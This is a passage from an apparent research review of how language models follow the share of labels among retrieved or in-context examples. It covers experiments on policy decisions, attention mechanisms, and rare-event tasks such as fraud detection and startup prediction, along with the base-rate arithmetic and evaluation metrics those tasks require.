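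Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. On the fictional policies, changing the recorded decisions moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 37.5 points with its thinking mode on and by 55.1 with it off. Some of this reduction may have occurred because thinking also made DeepSeek much stricter, lowering its approval rate without past cases from 54% to 25%.

### Share, similarity or mere presence

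The effect of the recorded decisions could come from the share of approvals, from the decision on the most similar case, or from having any past cases in the prompt. The main experiment can't separate the first two, because the three decisions in each prompt always matched. A researcher could separate them by using two approvals and one denial, and moving the denial between the most and least similar cases.

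Another experiment shows that the effect depends on which past cases carry the labels, not only on the share of approvals. DeepSeek decided the same 65 requests next to past cases written for a different request under the same policy. Raising the share of approvals from 0 to 100% increased approval by only 9 points (0 to 16.5), compared with 43 points for the request's own past cases in the same run.

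The mere presence of past cases can't explain the effect either, because the same three cases moved the decision in opposite directions depending on whether they were marked as approvals or denials. The approval rate was also nearly the same when a search returned no cases (53.6%) as when there was no search (55.6%).

In other settings, earlier judgments may affect a model's answers even when they are evenly split. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models judge code, forum comments and meals, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier items whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. Even the evenly split history changed the probability of "no" by about 10 points. The direction of this change is unclear, because Temkit describes a shift toward "no", but the negative score means a shift toward "yes" under the paper's own formula. In a follow-up with two small models, even a history of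 mostly "no" answers raised the probability of "yes". The experiment is therefore better evidence that earlier judgments affect answers than that models follow the majority.

Only one of the three possible causes would be a label-proportion shortcut. A model takes this shortcut if the share of approvals among the retrieved cases changes its decision even though the rules settle the request or the facts show that the past decisions don't apply. Copying the decision on the most similar case is a different error, because it ignores how many of the other cases agree. A shift caused by the mere presence of retrieved cases would occur at any label proportion.

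By this standard, Yao and colleagues show strong reliance on labels but not a pure shortcut. Their clearest test for a pure shortcut used 24 requests that can be decided from the rules with one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time with no past cases, 93.8% with three correctly decided ones, and 81.2% when the decisions on those three were reversed. Reversed labels did no measurable harm compared with having no past cases. The 12.5-point gap between correct and reversed labels is inconclusive because its interval ran from −1.5 to 31.9.

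### The case for following past decisions

Rules often leave room for judgment, and past decisions show how an organisation has exercised that judgment. If Steam usually refunds players who lose an advertised feature, a customer with the same complaint can reasonably expect a refund. A model that ignored past decisions would treat similar cases differently.

Past decisions may also be more accurate than a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives this as a reason for courts to follow earlier rulings, which may come from more experienced judges who pooled their views and had more time. Unlike a binding ruling, a decision followed only for its likely accuracy loses its force once it is shown to be wrong. Following it for the sake of consistency is then harder to justify. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Precedent and Analogy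 in Legal Reasoning*, notes that it is unclear why similarity between two situations is a reason to treat them alike.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) provides experimental support for using precedents. The tasks were to moderate comments for three Reddit communities and to rate the toxicity of posts as two groups of people would. For each new case, a search found 15 past decisions, a language model judged whether each one applied, and the final decision relied only on those that did. In four of the five groups, this method matched the group's own judgments 21 to 33 percentage points more often than a model that used written guidelines. In the fifth, the gain was about 11 points and could have been due to chance.

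The comparison favours past decisions somewhat, since success meant agreeing with the group that had made them. It still shows that counting past decisions can work well after the features of the cases have been compared. In those four groups, people who read the past cases but could decide freely did no better than with written guidelines, so the gain seems to have depended on making the chosen precedents binding.

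Whether deference to past cases is a fault also depends on the standard for a good decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal and varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy, while professional judges responded to sympathy. A legal formalist would prefer GPT-4o's approach.

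### Where deference fails

US immigration practice shows how an organisation might limit its reliance on past approvals. USCIS, the agency that decides visa petitions, set out its policy on requests to extend an approved petition in a 2004 memo, *The Significance of a Prior CIS Approval of a Nonimmigrant Petition*. Officers who depart from the earlier approval must identify a material error, changed circumstances or new information. The agency restored this policy in 2021 for requests with the same parties and facts, according to JD Supra's *USCIS Reinstates Prior Deference Policy*. A retrieved refund case usually involves a different customer and different facts, so there is less reason to defer to it.

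When the past cases are only loosely relevant, their facts may do more harm than their decisions. In the experiment with cases written for another request, the recorded decisions kept about a fifth of their effect on DeepSeek, while the facts kept about three-quarters. Removing the decisions from irrelevant cases would therefore leave much of the problem.

Correct records can mislead when they are stored selectively, as in the factory that keeps records of every failed pump but of few sound ones. If a refund desk keeps all its denials, in case customers appeal, but few of its approvals, a model that follows the retrieved decisions may deny requests that the desk normally approves.

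Wrong decisions in the stored cases do the most direct damage. Yao and colleagues reversed some of the labels in a store of 468 fictional cases and let a keyword search choose three cases for each request. Reversing a random 25% of the labels moved DeepSeek's decisions about 18 points toward the errors. Reversing only 10% moved them 53 points when the errors were in the cases that the search ranked highest. A database's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends on how often the wrong cases reach the prompt.

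If a system stores its own decisions, its errors can also spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that answers questions about health records by consulting its past answers. The agent was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of 100 correct examples, and 13.0% when it also stored every answer it gave. Storing only answers that matched the known solution raised its accuracy to 38.9%, but a refund desk has no known solutions for its borderline cases.

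An accurate record of past outcomes can still mislead, because a sound decision can fail by chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, showed 11 models the success rates of two tools and told them that the more reliable one had just failed. The models chose the less reliable tool for the next run 0.4% of the time when their memory held an irrelevant note, and 11.6% of the time when it held a lesson that the same model had written after the failure. Most of the effect arose when the log contained no statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably suggest a fault. Six models showed a clear effect. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the study ruled out an effect of 10 percentage points or more.

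## How label counts can add up inside a model

The experiments so far show that the label proportion and the examples' similarity to the query both influence a model's answers. Research on the internal workings of language models suggests this happens because the mechanism that reads the examples adds up their labels, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query.

### Attention as a weighted vote

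A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of positions, roughly one per word. Through a mechanism called attention, each position collects information from earlier ones. A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads that do this. Each head gives the available positions weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted sum of their information. The last position in the prompt, right after the query, matters most for classification because the model predicts the label from it.

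*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* proposes an account of what these heads add up. In a model's later layers, each label's position holds information about both the label and the example before it. One part of the head encodes the query and another encodes the example (the paper calls these parts "two towers"), and the match between the two determines how much weight the label gets. In a toy prompt for GPT2-large, "love" and "like" were labelled "bar", while "eight" and "two" were labelled "foo". The model labelled "one" as "foo", as expected if number words match other number words.

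This amounts to a similarity-weighted vote, like the distance-weighted one that Wang and colleagues used on tables, but with weights that the head computes itself. The total for label $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label.

Suppose a prompt describes eight pumps. One failed and closely resembles the query, so it gets a weight of 3. The other seven survived but are quite different from the query, so they get a weight of 1 each. Survival wins by 7 to 3, even though none of the survivors is a good match.

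| Weight of the close failure | Total for failure | Total for survival | Failure's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 1 | 7 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 53% |

If the head favors close examples more strongly and gives the close failure a weight of 8, failure wins by 8 to 7. If the head weights all examples equally, failure's share of the vote is its label proportion, 1/8.

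### Why proportion and similarity blend

The odds in this vote are the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{S_+}{S_-} = \frac{n_+}{n_-} \times \frac{\bar w_+}{\bar w_-}$$

The first ratio is the number of positive examples divided by the number of negative ones, and the second is the average weight of the positives divided by that of the negatives. For the pumps, their product is 1/7 × 3 = 3/7.

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the ratio of label counts as the prior odds and the ratio of average weights as the likelihood ratio. The query's average similarity to the positive examples roughly estimates how common the query's features are among positives, so a similarity-weighted vote can be a sound way to classify. It becomes a label-proportion shortcut when the weights differ too little to reflect the strength of the evidence. The sum also doesn't correct for label counts that someone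 chose on purpose.

Even a model that weights examples by similarity may give retrieved neighbours nearly equal weights, because they all resemble the query. Its vote then comes close to the neighbours' label proportion.

### The 2024 test

*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* supports this account with evidence from Llama-7B and GPT-J, two small models that are out of date. Each prompt contained four sentences labelled with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so the models had to work out from the examples what each label meant. Twelve heads in each model mattered most, six for each label. Disabling the six for the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

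One study of majority-label bias removed the last example and its label, which left two examples of "bar" and one of "foo". On average over five datasets, total attention on "foo" fell in the attention heads for "foo", and total attention on "bar" rose in the heads for "bar".

This result fits the account but is weak evidence for it. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so removing a position shifts its weight to the remaining ones. The removed example was also the last one before the query, so recency bias could explain part of the change.

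In another, more informative experiment, the researchers amplified the signal from the rarer label in the same 12 heads. Removing an example then changed accuracy by 29% less in Llama-7B and 15% less in GPT-J. These heads therefore seem to carry some of the majority-label bias, but most of it remained. The paper presents its account as a hypothesis.

### Evidence from newer models

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested a similar account in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in only one part and copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which signals changed the answer. In one pair, the second prompt replaced an example's sentence with one from a different class. Copying the outputs of just 20 heads in Qwen3-4B reproduced about 60% of the resulting change in the answer.

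These heads respond to a sentence's class rather than its exact wording. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with another of the same class, the answer barely changed. The heads were therefore comparing a feature of the query with a feature of the examples, which a model that only counted labels would not do.

For a single head, the total weight on the labels whose examples match the query's class is approximately

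$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + r}$$

where $n$ is the number of matching examples, $N$ is the number of all examples, $e^L$ is the weight of a matching example relative to a non-matching one, and $r$ covers the attention that goes to the rest of the prompt. With $n=1$, $N=8$, $e^L=3$ and $r=0$, this gives 3/10, the same share as in the pump example.

For prompts with 12 examples, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured weight for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. With 18 examples, it predicted too much attention on the matching labels for more than 90% of the heads. Each head seemed to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there were. One head in Qwen3-4B gave them 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine.

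Adding more positives to a prompt may therefore increase their influence by less than the sum of their separate effects. But the prompts in these tests had the same number of examples in every class, so the results don't show how the heads would divide their attention when some classes have more examples than others. Gao and Gao report that models could correctly choose a label that appeared only once, provided that other labels appeared more than once. A single fraudulent example among many legitimate ones can therefore still influence the prediction, at least in principle.

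Other parts of the model counteract the vote. About two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B lower the probability of the most recent label, and without them the model is biased toward that label. The final layers also contain components that process each position separately. Gao and Gao interpret these as a pull toward the most frequent label, a kind of class prior, because the components resisted the change in the answer when the query's class changed. But the labels in those prompts were balanced, so no label was the most frequent, and the interpretation still needs to be tested with uneven counts.

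### What a single attention layer can learn

One attention layer can easily count every label in a prompt by giving all the examples equal weight. Counting only the labels of the nearest few examples is much harder. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, Wu and Cao (2026) studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single attention layer. They proved that one pass through it can't always give the majority label of the *K* nearest examples when *K* is an odd number above 1 and the prompt has at least two other examples.

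The case of *K* = 3 shows why. Suppose pump X is closer to the query than pumps Y and Z.

- In one prompt, X, Y and Z are the three nearest pumps. If Y and Z failed and X survived, the majority label is "failed", so Y and Z together must outweigh X.
- In another prompt, two other pumps are even closer to the query, and one of them failed while the other survived. X is now the third nearest and has the deciding vote, whatever happened to Y and Z, so X must outweigh the two of them together.

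Adding closer pumps doesn't change the relative weights of X, Y and Z, so a single pass will get at least one of these cases wrong.

The same layer can solve the problem with chain-of-thought, producing intermediate results before the final answer. At each step, it puts nearly all its attention on the nearest unused example. It adds that example's label to a running total, as +1 or −1, and records which example it used. This record lowers the example's score below those of all the unused examples. After *K* steps, the sign of the total gives the majority label.

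Wu and Cao also proved that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find this solution even if the layer is trained only on the first step, picking the single nearest example. In a simulation with 20 examples per prompt, accuracy approached 100% for *K* = 1, 3 and 5. Versions trained to answer in one pass did substantially worse for *K* = 3 and 5.

The training proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the examples' features are spread evenly over a sphere, that the two labels are equally likely, and that the labels of different examples are uncorrelated. It also keeps part of the layer fixed during training and uses the exact average error instead of a finite sample. The intermediate results are lists of numbers, not written sentences. Deployed models have many layers and learn from text, so the proof doesn't show that they find neighbours this way or need written reasoning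 to do so. A model that followed the procedure perfectly would still only be performing a neighbour vote.

### Label propagation and the model's own guess

The simple vote leaves out what the model already knows about the query. Chen, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning*, include this by comparing in-context learning to label propagation, a method that spreads labels from labelled cases to similar unlabelled ones. In their account, the prediction is approximately

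$$\hat y \approx \sum_{i=0}^{k} s_i\,y_i$$

where $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the labels of the examples, $y_0$ is the model's initial guess for the query, and each $s_i$ is the strength of that label's influence. In the pump example, survival was ahead by 7 to 3. If the model recognises the query's readings as signs of failure and gives this guess a weight of 6, failure wins by 9 to 7.

The account assumes that the examples activate a concept the model learned in training, and that similar inputs have similar labels. The second assumption fails when a small difference changes the label, as when one of two otherwise similar pumps has a new bearing.

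Chen and colleagues also don't measure the strengths $s_i$. They substitute the share of examples with the query's true label, and find that accuracy rises with this share. This only weakly supports their account, because almost any sensible classifier would do better on queries whose neighbours have the right label. They also find that Llama-3-8B is often more accurate than a vote of the same examples, so it isn't just counting them.

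One extreme setting in their experiments shows the influence of label counts more directly. Their search method pulls examples with the same label closer together before it picks the nearest eight. At the strongest setting, the query's content doesn't affect the choice, and all eight examples almost certainly have the same label. On news articles with four possible topics, a vote of these examples was right 25.0% of the time, as expected from always giving the same answer. Llama-3-8B was right 25.4% of the time with these examples and 70.5% with none. On film reviews, it scored 68.4%, compared with 49.5% for the vote and 86.3% with no examples, so the content of the reviews still had some effect on its answers.

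In a weighted vote, a label that none of the examples carry gets a total of zero no matter how sharp the weights are, so the model can choose it only through its own guess. Llama-3-8B may also have avoided the other three topics because their names didn't appear among the examples, which differs from giving too much weight to a majority. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) reports that accuracy falls sharply when the correct label is missing from the examples but usually stays above zero. A mechanism that only copies labels from the prompt can't explain these correct answers.

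*In-Context Fixation* (2026) also studies prompts whose examples all have the same label. It identifies attention heads that promote the labels shown in the prompt. These heads are sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary for it, which suggests that many parts of the model contribute to it.

### Why similar models differ

A weighted vote explains how label proportion and similarity can both affect one prediction, but not why one model gives close examples much more weight than distant ones while another of about the same size weights them almost equally. It also doesn't explain why some models rely more on their own guess.

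The models that Gao and Gao studied have similar types of heads but use them differently. When every label in the prompt was different, Llama-3.2-3B still answered with one of those labels 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. In the Qwen3 family, as model size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the influence of the examples grew faster than the influence of the label words' ordinary meanings. It is unknown whether this continues in the much larger models now in commercial use.

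Training data is one plausible source of the differences. Gao and Gao trained tiny transformers from scratch to see when the models would learn to avoid copying labels that appeared only once. The models learned this only when the training data made copying such labels a mistake.

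## Fraud detection and the arithmetic of rare events

A model that follows the label proportion in its prompt can make two opposite errors when an event is rare. If someone balances the examples, half of them are fraudulent, and the model raises far too many alarms. If the examples are a random sample of past payments, they usually include no fraud, and the model misses almost all fraudulent payments.

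### Too many alarms or too few

Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent, and a classifier flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 20% of the legitimate ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 80%. Among 10,000 real payments, it flags 80 of the 100 frauds but also 1,980 of the 9,900 legitimate payments, so its precision is only 80/2,060, or about 3.9%. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, give the general formula:

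$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, $R$ is recall, and $F$ is the share of negatives that the classifier flags. To reach 50% precision at a 1% base rate with the same recall, the classifier could flag at most about 0.8% of legitimate payments.

The next table applies the formula to this classifier at several base rates. It also gives the factor by which a balanced prompt overstates the odds of a positive, and the chance that eight random examples include no positives.

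| Base rate | Precision | Odds overstated by | No positives in eight random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 22.1% | 53% | 3.5 | 14% |
| 3.5% | 13% | 28 | 75% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 99 | 92% |
| 0.13% | 0.5% | 768 | 99% |

If 1% of payments are fraudulent and a payment's features are 20 times as common among frauds as among legitimate payments, that payment has about a 17% chance of being fraudulent. A model that took its prior of 50% from a balanced prompt would estimate 95%, though it would still rank suspicious payments above ordinary ones. A model that followed only the label proportion couldn't rank payments, and its precision would be 1%, the base rate.

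At a 1% base rate, it takes 69 randomly chosen examples to have an even chance of including at least one fraud. Even if one of eight examples is a fraud, the proportion of frauds is 12.5%, far below a 50% cut-off.

Retrieved neighbours contain more frauds, but there may still be too few for the model to detect fraud. Suppose each neighbour retrieved for a fraudulent payment has a 10% chance of being a fraud, ten times the base rate. If those chances are independent, four or more of the eight neighbours will be frauds only about 0.5% of the time. A model that flags a payment only when at least half of its examples are frauds would miss nearly every case.

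The neighbours' labels would still be useful with a lower cut-off. A rule that flags a payment if at least one neighbour is a fraud would catch 57% of frauds. If each neighbour of a legitimate payment has a 1% chance of being a fraud, the rule would also flag about 8% of legitimate payments, so its precision would be about 7%. In real data, the neighbours' labels may be far from independent, because frauds of the same kind can cluster.

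Low precision can be acceptable if checking an alarm is cheap. Bulgakov and Turchin calculate the share of losses that a classifier saves as

$$R\left(e - \frac{k}{P}\right)$$

where $R$ is recall, $P$ is precision, $e$ is the chance that acting on a correct alarm prevents the loss, and $k$ is the cost of acting on one alarm divided by the cost of one event. Suppose checking a payment costs 2% of a typical fraud and prevents the loss 80% of the time. At 3.9% precision and 80% recall, the classifier saves about 23% of the losses. At the 0.5% precision in the table's last row, the checks would make the total cost more than three times that of doing nothing.

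### Fraud detection with 20 similar transactions

*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) tested retrieved neighbours on four public fraud datasets. CCF and IEEE-CIS contain real transactions (CCF's are European card payments), while CCFRAUD and PAYSIM are simulated. Each test set had 8,000 transactions and kept the original fraud rate, which ranged from 0.13% to 5.98% across the datasets.

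FinFRE-RAG first trains a random forest on past transactions to find the ten most useful features. For each new transaction, it keeps only past transactions with the same categories, such as card type. It adds these requirements in order of importance and stops before one would leave no candidates. It then picks the 20 candidates whose standardised numbers have the highest cosine similarity to the new transaction's. The prompt describes each one in words and adds "It is a fraud" or "It is not a fraud". The model scores the new transaction from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as a prediction of fraud.

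The search doesn't control the label mix, so a prompt can contain from 0 to 20 frauds. The table gives F1 for the language models with retrieved neighbours and for three ordinary classifiers trained on the past transactions.

| Predictor | PAYSIM (0.13% fraud) | CCF (0.17%) | IEEE-CIS (3.5%) | CCFRAUD (5.98%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
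| Qwen3-14B | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| TabM | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The retrieved transactions helped a lot, since without examples no language model had an F1 above 0.14 on any dataset. Some language models beat a random forest or XGBoost, another classifier built from decision trees, on some datasets. But TabM, a neural network designed for tables, beat every language model on all four datasets.

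### Did Gemma take a shortcut?

Tan and colleagues report that Gemma 3 often relied mainly on the share of frauds among the neighbours, while Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B also considered differences between the query and its neighbours. They cite an analysis of Gemma's predictions but give no figures from it. The indirect evidence is that the other two models benefited from more neighbours, while Gemma gained less or got worse as the extra neighbours became less similar and their labels more mixed.

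The neighbours' influence is clearest on PAYSIM, whose test set had only 13 frauds. For 11 of them, all the retrieved neighbours were frauds, and for the other two, none were. All six models had a recall of 85%, or 11 of 13. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models often followed the majority label, which they call a weakness of their method.

The uniform recall is not conclusive, because a model that compared features carefully would also flag a payment whose 20 closest matches were all frauds. The two misses are more informative. The random forest found all 13 frauds with a precision of 65%, so the features contained evidence about those two. But the forest learned from millions of transactions, and a model that sees only 20 legitimate ones may be unable to recognise that evidence. PAYSIM's account-balance columns can also reveal the label, as Tan and colleagues warn, so results on PAYSIM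 may not carry over to real payments.

Gemma 3-12B and Qwen3-14B found the same number of frauds, but their reported precision implies that Gemma raised about 7 false alarms and Qwen about 170. Tan and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models sometimes overinterpret harmless differences between similar transactions. If the search has already used most of the relevant evidence, as it seems to have on PAYSIM, following the neighbours' label proportion is sound and isn't a label-proportion shortcut.

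Neighbours in IEEE-CIS have more mixed labels, and Gemma lost its advantage on that dataset, as Tan and colleagues expected. But the loss was small, and Gemma 3-27B still did better than three of the four reasoning models. Both Gemma models beat all four on CCFRAUD. Reliance on pure neighbourhoods may explain Gemma's lead on PAYSIM and CCF, but Tan and colleagues don't use it to explain the CCFRAUD result.

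### What the fraud experiments leave open

None of the experiments by Tan and colleagues separates the effect of the labels from that of the features. In one, Tan and colleagues replaced the ten most useful features with ten random ones, which lowered performance on both datasets. On IEEE-CIS, Qwen3-14B's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, fell from 0.60 to 0.32. But the search for neighbours uses the same ten features as the prompt, so replacing them also changes which neighbours it finds and what labels they have.

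Tan and colleagues' results suggest that some models follow the label proportion, but their study did not test for the shortcut. They didn't change the neighbours' labels while keeping everything else fixed, or compare the models with a vote of the same neighbours.

The answer format also had a large effect. When Gemma 3-12B had to answer yes or no instead of giving a score, its F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.26 on PAYSIM and from 0.79 to 0.26 on CCF. This drop doesn't show whether the model was comparing features, because the change in format could have moved its effective cut-off without affecting how well it ranked the transactions. Qwen3-14B's F1 on CCF rose from 0.31 to 0.49 with yes-or-no answers.

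One explanation from GPT-OSS-20B suggests that the model both counts labels and compares features. Without examples, it gave a fraudulent $12 payment a score of 2 because the amount was low and the email provider was common. With retrieved neighbours, it raised the score to 4. Its stated reason was that most of the examples with a Gmail address, a credit card and a high value for one anonymous feature were frauds, and it listed five of them. This reason relies on the label proportion among examples that match on particular features. The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its score, but changing the labels of those five examples would be an easy way to check.

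### Credit default as a milder case

The same arithmetic matters much less when positives are fairly common. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, with extended thinking off, to predict which credit-card clients would default. The base rate was 22.1%, but every prompt had six examples of clients who defaulted and six of clients who didn't, which overstated the odds of default by a factor of 3.5. Twelve clients chosen at random would include at least one who defaulted about 95% of the time.

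| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.498 | 0.719 | 0.481 |
| Logistic regression | 0.708 | 0.247 | 0.366 | 0.733 | 0.512 |
| Random forest | 0.668 | 0.373 | 0.479 | 0.790 | 0.577 |

Claude flagged about 20% of the 2,000 test clients, close to the true default rate and far below the 50% default rate among the examples in its prompt. Its AUROC was 0.719, well above the 0.5 expected from a model that only followed the proportion of labels in the prompt.

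The label proportion may still have had a partial effect. Claude might have flagged fewer clients if the examples had matched the true default rate, and its 20% could come from general knowledge of how often people default. Each request also contained 20 clients, so Claude could compare them with one another as well as with the examples. Datta and Prahallad never varied the label proportion, so their study doesn't test for the shortcut.

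They did vary which clients served as examples while keeping the 6–6 split. Choosing the clients that a random forest found hardest to classify lowered recall from 0.473 to 0.348, and choosing typical ones lowered it to 0.403. AUROC hardly changed in either case. The examples' content can therefore shift how readily a model predicts a positive, even when the label counts stay the same. Each condition used only one set of examples, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain.

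Claude's main weakness was ranking. When Datta and Prahallad limited the prompt to eight useful features and added the random forest's predicted probability for each client, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.782. Adding Claude's predictions to a random forest did not significantly improve it, probably because both models had the same features.

The higher base rate also raises the precision. Claude's results imply that it flagged about 12% of the clients who didn't default. With the same error rates and a 1% base rate, its precision would fall from 52.5% to 3.8%, and the random forest's would fall from 66.8% to about 6.7%.

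### Too many alarms without any examples

Models can raise many false alarms for reasons other than the prompt's label proportion. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models on simulated bank transfers. In the main dataset, 0.12% of the transfers were money laundering. One version of the prompt had eight illicit examples and four legitimate ones, and the other had no examples.

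With no examples in the prompt, six of the seven models caught at least 97.8% of the illicit transfers, but they flagged legitimate ones almost as often, so their precision was about what they would have got by flagging everything. Since these prompts had no label proportion, something else must have caused the over-flagging. The task instructions are one possibility.

All seven models caught fewer illicit transfers when given the examples, although two-thirds of the examples were illicit. This doesn't rule out label following, because a model that already flags nearly everything would also flag less if its flagging rate moved toward the prompt's 67%. The researchers kept the label mix fixed, so the experiment can't show whether the models followed it.

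The prompts also had a serious flaw, as Nitarach and colleagues acknowledge. They never identified which transfer the model was supposed to judge, and about 9% of the prompts in the main dataset omitted that transfer. A model given such prompts has almost no evidence about the transfer, so a Bayesian who knew the base rate would answer "legitimate" every time. The models' poor precision is therefore weak evidence of how well they could compare features in a better prompt.

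### Measures that expose the problem

Accuracy is as poor a measure for fraud as it is for machine failures. On PAYSIM, a classifier that never predicted fraud would make only 13 errors in 8,000 transactions, for an accuracy of 99.84%. Gemma 3-12B's results imply about 2 missed frauds and 7 false alarms, or 9 errors in total. Its accuracy is therefore only 0.05 percentage points higher, even though it finds 11 of the 13 frauds.

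F1 can mislead if the test set has too many positives. In *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of phone calls, a classifier that labels every call as fraud has an F1 of 0.50 when one-third of the test calls are fraudulent and 0.80 when two-thirds are. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on fraudulent and legitimate calls, is 0.50 in both cases. In the July 2026 tests, 15 of the 27 model-prompt combinations scored much like this classifier, with an F1 near 0.80 that would look good on its own.

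Evaluations should therefore report precision at the real base rate, along with recall. Testing a model on every transaction can take a lot of computation, so Nitarach and colleagues estimated both from a smaller set. They kept all 1,251 illicit transfers from the main test set and a sample of about 2,500 legitimate ones, then weighted each legitimate transfer by the number it represented, which was about 470 or more for most of them. Flagging every transfer has a precision of 33.3% on this sample before weighting and about 0.12% after.

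A precision–recall curve shows how precision changes as the cut-off moves. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for using it with imbalanced data. An ROC curve plots the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged, and neither share depends on the base rate. The classifier that flags 80% of frauds and 20% of legitimate payments is therefore at the same point on the curve whether its precision is 80% or 3.9%.

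The area under the precision–recall curve is not always the better summary, though. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that it is better for comparing models on imbalanced data. They show that it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that the curve is an imprecise estimate when samples are small and positives are rare. Recall is also imprecise in small samples. With 11 of 13 frauds found on PAYSIM, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 98%.

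Both curves depend only on how the model ranks the cases, so they don't show whether its probabilities are right. If a balanced prompt multiplies every payment's odds of fraud by 99, the ranking doesn't change. Checking calibration does reveal the error. Among payments that a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance of fraud, about 30% are fraudulent. A model that takes its prior from a balanced prompt would give probabilities much higher than the actual rates.

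With retrieved neighbours, a model that uses only the label proportion can still rank payments well, because fraudulent payments tend to have more frauds among their neighbours. Researchers therefore have to measure the ranking among queries with the same label proportion. For instance, they could take all the queries for which 2 of the 20 neighbours are frauds and check whether the model scores the fraudulent queries higher than the legitimate ones. A model that uses only the proportion would score every query in that group equally, while one that also uses evidence the search missed would rank them better.

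This test needs enough frauds at each proportion. PAYSIM's 13 are far too few, and each has either only fraudulent neighbours or no fraudulent neighbours. The IEEE-CIS test set is more promising because it contains about 280 frauds and the neighbours' labels are more mixed.

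## Predicting startup success from similar founders and companies

Investors often judge a new company by its resemblance to earlier ones, and very few companies become big successes. A model that follows the share of successes among its examples could do a lot of harm. A founder's career is much weaker evidence of success than a film review's wording is of the reviewer's opinion, so a sound prediction should usually stay fairly close to the base rate. A prompt that misrepresents the base rate will therefore change more predictions about startups than about reviews.

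No published study of startups or other rare events seems to have tested directly whether some models follow the share of positives while others compare features. The startup results so far narrow the question but don't settle it.

### Nine thousand founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 9,000 anonymised founder profiles, mostly of people who started US companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's industry, education, earlier jobs and any previous company sales or stock-market listings. A founder counts as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed at a valuation above that amount. By this standard, 810 of the founders (9%) succeeded, compared with about 1.9% in the real world. The benchmark uses a higher rate to make results more stable.

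The benchmark's score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

F0.5 weights precision more heavily than recall because backing a bad company costs an investor more than missing a good one. A model with 60% precision and 20% recall has an F0.5 of 43%, while one with 20% precision and 60% recall has an F0.5 of 23%. Both models have an F1 of 30%.

The paper reports these results for nine models prompted without examples. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the 9% success rate.

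| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Share of founders flagged as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 10.1% | 21.2% | 3% |
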